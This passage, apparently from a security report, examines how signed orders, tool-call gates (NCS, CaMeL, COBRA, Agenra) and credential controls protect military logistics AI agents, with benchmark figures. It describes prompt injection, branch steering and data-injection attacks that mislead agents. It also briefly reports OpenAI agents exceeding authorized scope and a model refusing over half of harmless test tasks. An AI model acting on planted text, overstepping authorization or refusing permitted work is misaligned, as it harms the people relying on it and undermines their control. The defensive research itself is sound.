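Signing was also rare among deployed agents. Dalugoda cites a survey, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, in which only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Payment companies have gone further. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a hash ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a purchase. It also describes a proposed extension that prevents replays by making each mandate usable only once. MAVLink signing is therefore the closest of these to a command system in use, and it is the only one that can't identify an individual sender.

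### Can quantum computers or AI break the signatures?

All the digital signatures described here are secure only if nobody can compute a private key from its public key. A large enough quantum computer could do this for RSA and for elliptic-curve schemes such as Ed25519 and ECDSA P-256. No such computer is publicly known to exist.

A more urgent warning came in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. The National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that the discoveries affect systems in current use, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

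Nobody has said publicly which schemes are weaker, or by how much. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and advises treating anything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves as affected. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, int08h (2026) infers from such hints that P-256 offers much less security than people assumed, but notes that no public paper explains the problem or shows whether it extends to other curves.

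Ed25519 uses a different curve from P-256 but relies on the same kind of mathematical problem, so the estimate of 2¹²⁸ steps to forge a signature may be too high. HDP uses only Ed25519, and Nelson's receipts use either scheme. MAVLink signing uses neither RSA nor elliptic curves, so Prince's warning doesn't apply to it.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while its joint statement with two other agencies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both assessments can be right, because an attack that only a few states could afford would not threaten most people, but those states would probably target military orders with it.

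The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalized standards for the replacements in 2024. Two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are signature schemes, and the third, ML-KEM, protects encryption keys. All three are meant to resist quantum computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic state that the new weaknesses do not affect these schemes.

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found with help from its models, on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. The attack beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, but Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards and that delaying the switch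 would be riskier. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

HAWK, which NIST was considering as a further signature standard, fared worse. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on it. The attack cut the estimated effort to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic announced the result in July, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK never became a standard, but it had this weakness despite years of expert design.

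The review group therefore recommends hybrid schemes, which combine different kinds of mathematics, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports. The major's laptop could sign order 412 once with Ed25519 and once with ML-DSA:

- accept only if Verify(Ed25519) = valid and Verify(ML-DSA) = valid

An attacker would then have to forge both signatures. The verifier must reject an order that carries only one, or the attacker could leave out the signature that is harder to forge.

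The NSA wants operators of national security systems, which include military command and control, to start preparing for quantum attacks now. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that they should list every place where they depend on digital signatures and give priority to those that protect firmware, the software built into hardware, because these may be impossible to change later. The convoy order is less exposed to future attacks. A forgery method that first works in 2030 can't be used to move trucks under an order that expired in 2026, provided the verifier has stopped accepting the old signature scheme by then. But a truck that still uses its original key to check software updates in 2030 would be vulnerable.

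Post-quantum signatures are hardest to adopt on radio links because of their size. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. A MAVLink message can carry at most 255 bytes of content, so the ML-DSA signature alone would need ten messages. Preuß Mattsson, in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, warns that ML-DSA is too large for the most constrained radio systems and that banning elliptic curves without a smaller replacement would probably push their operators toward shared group keys. A brigade using a shared key could still detect an altered order, but it could no longer tell from the signature which holder of the key had sent it.

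## Can a signed order limit what a deceived AI does?

Suppose order 412 passes every check, but a planted line in the road report leads the agent to call the routing tool with the river road. The major's signature remains valid because it covers the order, not the tool call.

The remedy is to put a gate, made of ordinary software, between the model and its tools. The gate compares each proposed action with the signed order and blocks any that doesn't fit. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should make this decision at every tool call rather than trust an agent because it logged in correctly.

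### Signing the steps in advance

Weng and colleagues built a gate called Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS) for office workflows such as quarterly financial reports. The person giving the order writes it as a series of blocks and signs it before the agent starts. The convoy order might have four:

1. The text of the order, with nothing to execute.
2. Fetch the road report for the northern roads.
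3. Set convoy 7's route to the north bridge, by north road or mill road.
4. Send the route to convoy 7's drivers.

Blocks 2 to 4 contain templates. A template names one tool, fixes some of its arguments and limits the others, so block 3 fixes the convoy and the bridge but lets the model choose between two roads. Signing software then links the blocks, starting from the last:

- block 4 = template 4 + zeros
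- block 3 = template 3 + hash(block 4)
- block 2 = template 2 + hash(block 3)
- block 1 = text of the order + hash(block 2)
- head = hash(block 1) + number of blocks + signature on both

If an adversary adds the river road to template 3, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one in block 2. Updating block 2 breaks its match with block 1, and updating block 1 breaks its match with the head, which the adversary can't sign. One signature therefore protects all the steps and their order.

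When the agent starts work, the gate goes through the chain from the front:

1. It checks the signature on the head and stores the hash of block 1.
2. It hashes the next block. If the result matches the stored hash, it releases that block's template and no later one.
3. The model proposes a tool call, filling in only what the template leaves open.
4. The gate compares the tool and its arguments with the template. If they fit, the call goes ahead and the gate moves to the next block. If not, it blocks the call.

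The river road is not in template 3, so the gate blocks it. The agent also can't send the drivers a route before the gate approves one, because template 4 is still locked. Calls the gate has already allowed stay in effect after a failure, so a convoy that has left doesn't turn around.

The hash chain is needed to block altered worksheets. Weng and colleagues made three altered copies of a five-step worksheet, one with two blocks swapped, one with a single byte changed and one with an unsigned block added. A version of NCS that checked only the signature on the head carried out all three.

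The signed head has no field for a recipient, a sequence number or an expiry time. A military version would have to include these fields in block 1, and the gate would have to check them. Otherwise, an adversary could replay Monday's whole chain on Thursday.

### What the theorem guarantees

The gate's rule for an action a at step i is:

- allow a only if Verify(head) = 1, Verify(template i) = 1 and Satisfy(template i, a) = 1

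Weng and colleagues prove that an adversary with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting the gate to allow an action that no released template permits. The adversary would have to forge a signature to sign a new head, or find two inputs with the same hash to change, add or remove a block without breaking the chain. Planting text outside the signed blocks may change what the model proposes, but it can't release a template.

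The proof assumes the signature scheme and hash function are secure. The design also relies on the major keeping the signing key safe and on sound cryptographic hardware. It assumes nothing about the model, which may be completely deceived. In one test, an attack tuned to the small model Llama3-8B succeeded 84% of the time without a defense. With NCS, the model still called the attacker's chosen tool in 76% of cases, but the gate rejected every one of those calls.

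Weng and colleagues also ran NCS on AgentDojo's office tasks. The last two columns show how many tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With NCS | Tasks completed, no gate | With NCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
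| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% | 0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/36, so each model apparently faced only a few dozen cases, and the small changes in completed tasks may be chance. The 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini comes from a single attack, which counts as successful if the agent's answer mentions a certain hotel. NCS doesn't check what an agent writes to its user, so a deceived convoy agent could tell the major that the river road is safest, and the major might sign a new order to take it.

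In a second test, the attack left the choice of tool alone and changed only the tool's arguments, such as the payee and amount of a bank transfer. Without a gate, this worked in 51.8% of 85 cases on DeepSeek-Chat and in all of them on GPT-4o-mini. The rate for GPT-5 Reasoning was 9.4%, but mainly because it produced only twelve usable tool calls, eight of which the attack changed. NCS reduced all three rates to zero, which was nearly guaranteed because the signed order already contained the correct payee and amount.

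TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with longer office tasks, is a harder test of whether an agent can still do its job. On 30 tasks with no attack, the agent fully completed five without NCS and four with it. When Weng and colleagues planted instructions in the firm's files, the agent without NCS followed them in six tasks and completed only one task. With NCS, it followed none of the planted instructions and again completed four tasks.

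The cryptography took under 1.2 milliseconds for a five-step worksheet. But tasks took about 18 times as long under attack, because the gate kept blocking calls and the agent had to plan again. An adversary who can't divert convoy 7 might still delay it until the order expires at 18:00.

### Letting a model write the plan

A major under time pressure may not want to write out tool calls. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives that job to a language model but keeps the model away from anything an adversary could have written. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*:

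1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program. For the convoy, the program might fetch the road report, find out whether north road is open, and set the route accordingly.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to make sense of a text, a second, quarantined model reads it and returns a value. This model has no access to the tools that act.
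4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call if a policy forbids using that value there.

A planted line can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to a program that already exists. CaMeL doesn't include signed orders, though software could verify the major's signature before the planning model reads the request.

The protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction planted in the database did no harm in the first two agents, which treated it as data. But the second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, whose planning model treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The convoy agent would create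 the same weakness if it pasted the road report into its orders to the navigation agent.

Their correction, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with multi-CaMeL. The table shows the loss in usefulness for four of the models, measured by the share of harmless office tasks that teams of agents completed.

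| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because the test itself looked like an attack, so its row covers only the other 45. Stronger models lost less on this test, but on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL cut Fable 5's completion rate from 88.4% to 67.0%.

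CaMeL reduces task completion most for weaker models, partly because they have trouble writing a valid program. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that CaMeL halved the tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 61.9% to 30.9%. In tests of small models for *CapLite* (2026), agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of harmless tasks. A unit that runs a small model on its own vehicles would therefore lose more task completion by using CaMeL than one with access to a frontier model. NCS reduced task completion less in its own tests, but there the user supplies the steps, while CaMeL's planning model has to work them out.

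Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent committed to a plan before it saw any data. If the road report mentions a fallen tree that a crew could clear in ten minutes, an ordinary agent can ask the crew, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Fixed plans can also hide errors. In several runs, an agent that couldn't get data for the machine or dates it needed returned data for similar ones instead, and the program used it as if it were the right data.

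### A poisoned map and two permitted roads

Suppose the brigade has reopened mill road to trucks, so the agent may use either road to the north bridge. An adversary prepares an ambush on mill road and alters the map so that north road appears flooded. The agent chooses mill road, as a sensible human planner would. The gate allows the call because the tool and convoy are correct and the road is permitted.

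In the terms that Surapani and colleagues use, authority and information follow separate paths to the same decision. The major supplied the authority to use mill road, and the adversary supplied the reason to choose it. If A is the set of actions that the order permits, a gate guarantees only an upper limit:

- harm from a deceived agent ≤ the greatest harm that any action in A could do

Removing mill road from the order would lower that limit, but the convoy would then have no alternative if north road really did flood.

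Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this kind of attack "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a study of agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The adversary supplies false data that leads the agent down a harmful branch of an approved plan, without adding a new step. In one attack, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent's plan included a step to click that notice.

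*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 101 tasks, from bank transfers to warehouse logistics. In the test, branch steering attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that separated planning from untrusted data, but never against the paper's own defense, COBRA. COBRA sets limits on each branch before the agent sees any data. For example, it restricts which sites the agent may contact and which values the agent may enter. If a critical value is missing and no authorized source can provide it, COBRA asks the user.

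That result doesn't solve the convoy's problem. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits on the current branch. COBRA lets untrusted data choose a branch as long as the data satisfies those limits, so if they allow both roads, a false flood warning can still select mill road. COBRA also completed 97% as many tasks as the agent with separate planning, rather than 97% as many as an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues found that separate planning kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on computer tasks.

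False data can also imitate a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose body contained text that looked to the model like a second email from a trusted sender. In AgentDojo, attacks of this kind succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% for ordinary planted instructions. The agent was still doing what its user had asked, so defenses that look for a change of task had little to detect.

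| Defense | Data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Progent, a gate with rules for each tool | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

The strict setting also tracks indirect influence, such as a map entry that determines which road the program picks. With a policy against acting on untrusted data, it would block the choice of mill road even if the map were correct and north road really were under water, because the choice depends on the map either way. The lost tasks are largely due to this caution.

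A brigade could instead specify which sources the AI may use to choose between roads. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) developed *Agenra*, a policy language in which a rule can require that an email address come from a designated directory, or that a document come from a particular tool. A similar rule could accept road closures only from the brigade's engineers. It would stop a forged closure in a traveler's report. But if an adversary corrupts the engineers' database, the gate will apply the rule correctly and the convoy will still take mill road.

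*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes another approach, a gate that requires the agent to state its reasons in fixed fields, including any untrusted documents it relied on. The gate compares these fields with the server's facts and denies the action if they conflict or if the agent left out an untrusted source. It can also refer an uncertain or risky action to a person for review. A good explanation never gives the agent additional permissions. The gate admitted none of 96 seriously contradictory proposals, but Zhu and Wang wrote those test cases themselves, and their guarantee doesn't cover cases where the server's facts are false.

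For the convoy, the agent would have to state that it chose mill road based on the map. Someone could then check the flood warning against another source, such as a drone picture, before the trucks left.

### Missions that nobody can write out in advance

Order 412 is easy to sign because it describes one trip. An order to "keep the brigade supplied until Friday" is much harder. If the right plan depends on which of ten bridges are open, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, situations to consider, not counting fuel, weather or breakdowns.

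Foerster and colleagues measured how plans grow when an agent can't predict what it will find. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Their programs for operating a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and the agent used only about half of the steps in any one run.

Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents from NCS. They suggest signing such an agent's actions as it takes them, which would give investigators a reliable record but would not stop a bad action. The major could also sign an order that sets limits instead of steps, such as which convoys and roads it covers and a Friday expiry. A gate can enforce those limits, but they permit many more actions than a list of steps would, including some the major never considered.

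Some of those actions are harmful only in combination. Suppose the agent may send any convoy over any of four bridges. False road reports could lead it to send every convoy over the same bridge within an hour, making them an easy target. A gate that examines one route at a time would allow them all. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in the field. A brigade could cap the number of trucks on each bridge, but someone would have to anticipate the need for a cap before an adversary exploited the gap.

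Broad orders can also go wrong without an adversary. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized. A gate stops such an agent only where the order's limits are explicit.

### Errors in the gate

All these guarantees assume that the gate's code works as intended. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL, in its normal setting, did not always track untrusted data as it should have. Its interpreter lost the data's label when the quarantined model extracted a value, and 23.1% of the researchers' attacks succeeded.

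A subtler error occurs when data influences a value without becoming part of it. Suppose a program sets the route to north road and changes it to mill road only if the map shows a flood. If the map shows no flood, the route doesn't change, so the interpreter may label it as trusted. But an adversary who deleted a real flood from the map would have determined the route. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and that multi-CaMeL inherits the problem.

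Machine-checked proofs can rule out many coding errors. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote Agenra's central checks in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs about a program, and the gate runs the same functions that the proofs cover. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, but in October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A gate is a good candidate for such proofs because it can be far smaller and simpler than the model it controls.

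The proofs don't cover every part of the system. In Agenra, the parts that must still be trusted include the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the Lean core, the tools, and the policy. If a tool labelled "set route" also broadcasts the convoy's position, even a flawless gate will approve the call.

Mistakes in a policy can be hard to see. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example with file deletions that works equally well with bridges. Suppose the agent has two permissions, which the gate searches in this order:

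1. One crossing of the south bridge.
2. One crossing of the north bridge.

Suppose an agent holds two single-use permissions, the first for the south bridge and the second for the north. It can cross the north bridge and then the south. An officer then widens the first permission to cover either bridge, intending only to give the agent more freedom. The north crossing now uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover the south bridge, so the gate blocks a trip it used to allow. The gate also now allows two crossings of the north bridge, which nobody meant to permit.

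Agenra can check whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of actions that the old one did. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 revisions they had written, and it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that lost one. But a revision can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one crossing to two passes, so the brigade needs a separate rule if a second crossing must never happen.

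## What can a thief do with a commander's credentials, and what limits the damage?

Even a gate with no errors will carry out the orders of a thief who has the major's private key. An Ed25519 signature depends only on the key and the order, so if the major and the thief each signed order 412, their 64-byte signatures would be identical.

The ratio that measured the strength of a matching voice also works for signatures:

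- strength of a valid signature = P(valid | major) ÷ P(valid | thief with the key) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

A valid signature is close to proof that the sender had the commander's key, but it is no evidence that the sender was the commander rather than a thief who stole the key. A longer key would not help. The brigade can only limit how much a thief can order and for how long.

### Four ways to lose control of a credential

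Malware could copy the key file from the major's laptop. The thief could then sign orders from anywhere without needing the laptop again. The major would still have the original, so nothing would seem to be missing.

A session token gives a thief less. Anyone who copies the major's token for the brigade's planning system can send requests there as the major, and requiring a login code from the major's phone doesn't stop them because the major has already logged in. But the token works only in that system, and only until it expires or somebody cancels it.

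An adversary could also attack the office that records which public key belongs to which officer. Whoever controls that office's computers can register their own key as "logistics officer, key 4" or invent a new officer, without stealing anything from the major. Revoking key 3 would not disable the keys they registered.

An adversary who controls the major's laptop may not need to steal anything. The laptop can display "north bridge" while passing "river road" to the signing software, so the major approves "river road" without knowing it. Cryptocurrency users face the same problem. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) explains that some signing formats are much harder to read than others, so an attacker can disguise a harmful operation as a routine transaction.

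| What the adversary controls | Orders they can give | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Anything the major could order, from anywhere | Revoking the key |
| Session token | Whatever the logged-in session allows | Expiry, or cancelling the session |
| Issuing office | Anything, in anyone's name | Securing the office and rechecking every credential it issued |
| Commander's computer | Whatever the major approves without seeing it | Replacing the computer |

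### Three thefts and how long they went unnoticed

In May 2023, hackers whom US investigators linked to China began reading the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that the hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

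Microsoft's login system used that key to sign the tokens that show a user has logged in. With the key, the hackers could make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the Microsoft software that checked tokens let the hackers open government and company mailboxes too. They got into accounts at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

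The State Department noticed the misuse on June 15, about a month after the first known instance. The misuse may have begun earlier, because the published start date came from logs that went back only 30 days. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but could not establish how or when the hackers stole the key. It suspects the theft is connected to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group captured an engineer's login token and replayed it to enter the company's network. If that is right, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

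The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 involved both stolen session tokens and a false display. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that several Bybit employees had to sign each transfer from the exchange's reserves, using software from a supplier called Safe{Wallet}. According to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer on February 4 and used the developer's session tokens to enter Safe's cloud account the next day. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe as saying that the tokens let the attackers bypass multi-factor authentication. The attackers also tried and failed to register their own second-factor device, which might have given them lasting rather than temporary access.

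They then altered the interface that Bybit's employees used for signing. According to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026), the signers saw a routine transfer but approved a transaction that replaced the wallet's controlling code with the attackers' code. The signatures were valid, and the attackers did not have to steal a Bybit key. Bybit (2025) detected the theft on February 21, the day of the transfer and 17 days after the break-in at Safe, and put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

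The attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, came closest to hijacking a command system. Companies use Microsoft Intune to send commands to their computers and phones, including commands to erase lost devices. On March 11, 2026, attackers used compromised administrator accounts to create new ones with full powers and sent erase commands to Stryker's devices, according to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*. The devices carried out the commands because they came from authorized accounts. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* puts the number of erased devices at almost 80,000.

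The erasing took about three hours, according to an anonymous source cited by Specops. Stryker reported in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that orders, manufacturing and shipping were disrupted, and some patients had to wait for operations that needed personalized implants. The company first said it had found no malware, but investigators later discovered a file that the intruder had used to run commands and hide. The updates don't say when the break-in happened, so it is unclear how long the intruder was inside before the first erase command.

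These were civilian systems on the internet, and a closed military network would be harder to enter. But it would also have administrators, software suppliers and an office that issues credentials.

### Limits on what a stolen credential can do

The brigade could generate the major's private key inside a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder on the laptop could then use the chip to sign forged messages but couldn't copy the key, so the forgeries would continue only until somebody noticed and disconnected the laptop. Syed and colleagues point out that hardware protecting a key will still sign an attacker's message if the request comes through a permitted program. They cite preliminary statements by the exchange Binance, which estimated that it lost $6.3 billion in unauthorized withdrawals in October 2026, but whose investigation had found no evidence of leaked private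 keys.

Their own proposal deals with the false display. A separate service, which the computer building the transaction can't alter, records what the customer wants. Before the transaction is signed, an independent checker decodes its exact bytes and compares them with that record. The major could get similar protection from a small device with its own screen, which would show "river road" even if the laptop showed "north bridge". European payment rules already apply part of this idea by requiring the code that approves a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee.

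Short key lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a copied key. If the brigade replaces keys every 30 days, and a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief can use the key for 15 days on average and never more than 30. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends frequent, automatic replacement, such as monthly. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed this, then stopped replacing its consumer keys after a major outage linked to the manual procedure. Monthly replacement would have made the key useless long before 2023 if the hackers took it in 2021, but would still have left them up to a month to use it if they took it in May 2023.

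Giving a key a narrow scope limits the orders a thief can give with it. The brigade could issue one key for routing convoys and another for releasing ammunition, so that a thief who stole only the convoy key couldn't release ammunition. The limit fails if the software that checks the key doesn't enforce it, as happened with Microsoft's consumer key, which was meant to have a narrow scope.

Scope can also include a quantity. Syed and colleagues give each time period a budget and admit a request only if it fits:

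- amount already used + amount requested ≤ budget

Suppose the major's key can move at most 40 trucks a day. A thief could misdirect 40 trucks on the first day, but not the brigade's whole fleet. If the limit resets daily and nobody notices the theft, the thief could misdirect a total of 120 by the third day. In tests with synthetic payments, Syed and colleagues sent 64 simultaneous requests against a budget of 100 units, and the total never exceeded the budget in 20 trials. When they deliberately compromised the service that records what customers want, the malicious payments went through, but the budget still capped the total. The tests did not use real wallets or real customer authentication.

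Logs can help defenders end an intrusion sooner, although they don't block the thief. The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion through an alert it had written to monitor a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service, and it had not noticed the intrusion itself. As a stronger check, Google records many of its credentials in a database when it issues them, so a forged credential has no entry even if its signature is valid.

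The major's signing device could likewise report every order to headquarters over a separate link, and software could look for orders that the agent received but the device never reported. Sequence numbers provide another clue, because if a thief signs an order numbered 413, the agent will reject the major's own order 413 as a replay. Somebody has to investigate that rejection, though, because a busy major might just resend the order as 414.

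None of this helps if someone forces the major to sign. A duress signal lets a captive appear to cooperate. The signing device accepts two PINs, one of them for use under duress, and both produce a valid signature. Every order also carries an encrypted mark that records which PIN was used, because a mark that appeared only under duress would give the major away. If the mark indicates duress, the verifier holds the order and alerts headquarters. An adversary who can see the convoy will still notice that it isn't moving, so the deception may not last long.

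### Revocation has to reach the agent

Once the brigade discovers a theft, it revokes the key by sending every agent a signed notice to stop accepting it. An officer other than the major must be able to sign that notice, since the major may have been captured or may have lost the key. The notice also has to reach the agents, and an adversary who has stolen key 3 and can jam the radio will try to block it.

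The brigade can avoid depending on a single revocation notice by making the agent require regular proof that a key is still valid. Headquarters might sign a statement every hour that key 3 is valid for the next hour. If headquarters stops signing, the thief loses access within an hour, even if the notice never arrives. But a jammer can then stop the agent from accepting the real major's orders just by blocking the hourly statements.

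Syed and colleagues note that revocation can stop new signatures without cancelling those already released. The agent can check key 3 again before the trucks leave, but once they've left, somebody has to contact the drivers. Some actions can't be recalled. US bombers with crews can turn back after a nuclear attack order, but land-based missiles can't. The brigade also has to decide which past orders to distrust. If it can't date the theft, as Microsoft couldn't, it has to doubt every order the key has signed.

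### Do agents keep track of revoked authority?

Revoking an officer's authority can also cancel authority that the officer passed on. Suppose the brigade authorizes a major to route convoys, the major passes this authority to the convoy agent, and the convoy agent passes it to the navigation agent. The navigation agent can now route convoys whether or not the brigade has also authorized it directly. But if the brigade revokes the major's authority, the navigation agent can continue only if it has that direct authorization.

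A list of current permissions therefore isn't enough to apply a revocation correctly. The software also needs to know who authorized whom. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, a study from September, proved how much a list of permissions can hide. Let N be the number of people and agents below the top authority:

- histories with the same chains of authority but different futures ≥ 2^(N(N − 1)/2)

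With ten people and agents, there are 2⁴⁵ possibilities, or about 35 trillion. Ordinary software can handle this easily because it needs only 45 bits to tell them apart. A language model that works from a summary of past events has more trouble.

Choi and colleagues built pairs of artificial histories that ended with the same revocation and the same request. The rules allowed the request in one history and forbade it in the other, and a pair counted as right only if the model decided both cases correctly. Four open models worked from summaries of at most 256 tokens. Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When software also gave them the correct decision from a trusted record, three got all 16 right and the other got 15.

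OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history but none from the short summary. Shortening the history had removed the fact that decided the answer, so the two summaries in each pair were identical. No model could have used them to tell the histories apart, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 reasoned badly.

Agents often write their own summaries, so Choi and colleagues also had two models keep notes of up to 1,024 tokens and update them after every eight events. The models then received notice of a revocation and had to decide on a request.

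| Information available to the model | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Exact record of grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact record always fit within the 1,024 tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the errors. Some notes had lost a grant or kept one that was no longer valid. Others had enough information, but the model misused it. In one set of tests about expired grants, software could work out the right answers from Gemma's notes in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma got only 15 of those 30 right.

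In another experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 runs, and all eight took effect because no software checked them. In a further 128 runs, a gate compared each attempt with a trusted record. Qwen again attempted eight unauthorized actions, and the gate blocked them all. The gate did not improve Qwen's judgment, since Qwen got no complete pair right in either condition.

The tests used synthetic cases and few models, but the gap between the notes and the exact record is large enough to support keeping revocations in ordinary software. Choi and colleagues did not test a gate with an out-of-date record, which is what a convoy agent would have if it missed a revocation notice.

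### Requiring more than one signature

Under threshold approval, an order counts only if at least m of n named people approve it. The major, the brigade's operations officer and the deputy commander could each hold a key, and the gate could require two valid signatures on the same order before convoy 7 moves.

Suppose an adversary has a 2% chance of compromising each officer's key, and the three compromises are independent. The adversary can forge an order under the 2-of-3 rule if they have exactly two of the keys or all three:

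- P(forged order) = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The same calculation gives the chance that a genuine order fails. If each officer is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the 2-of-3 rule blocks an order when at least two are unreachable:

- P(blocked order) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Rule | Adversary can forge an order | Genuine order blocked | Adversary can forge an order, with a 1% shared risk |
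|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 2% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 27.1% | 1.0% |

The percentages for individual officers are illustrative. With these figures, requiring two of three officers makes forgery about 17 times less likely than relying on one named officer, and genuine orders fail less often. Requiring all three makes forgery rarer still, but it blocks more than a quarter of genuine orders.

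The last column adds a 1% chance of a single event that compromises all three keys, such as malicious code in the signing software that every officer uses. For the 2-of-3 rule, the calculation becomes:

- P(forged order) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00118 ≈ 1.1%

The risk is now more than nine times as high, and the shared event accounts for nearly all of it. Requiring a third signature barely helps, because the event compromises that key too. Bybit's loss was an event of this kind, because its signers were separate people who all relied on one supplier's interface. Syed and colleagues warn that apparently separate services can fail together if they share an administrator's credentials or a recovery secret. The brigade would gain more from giving the three officers different devices and software than from adding a fourth officer with the same kind of laptop.

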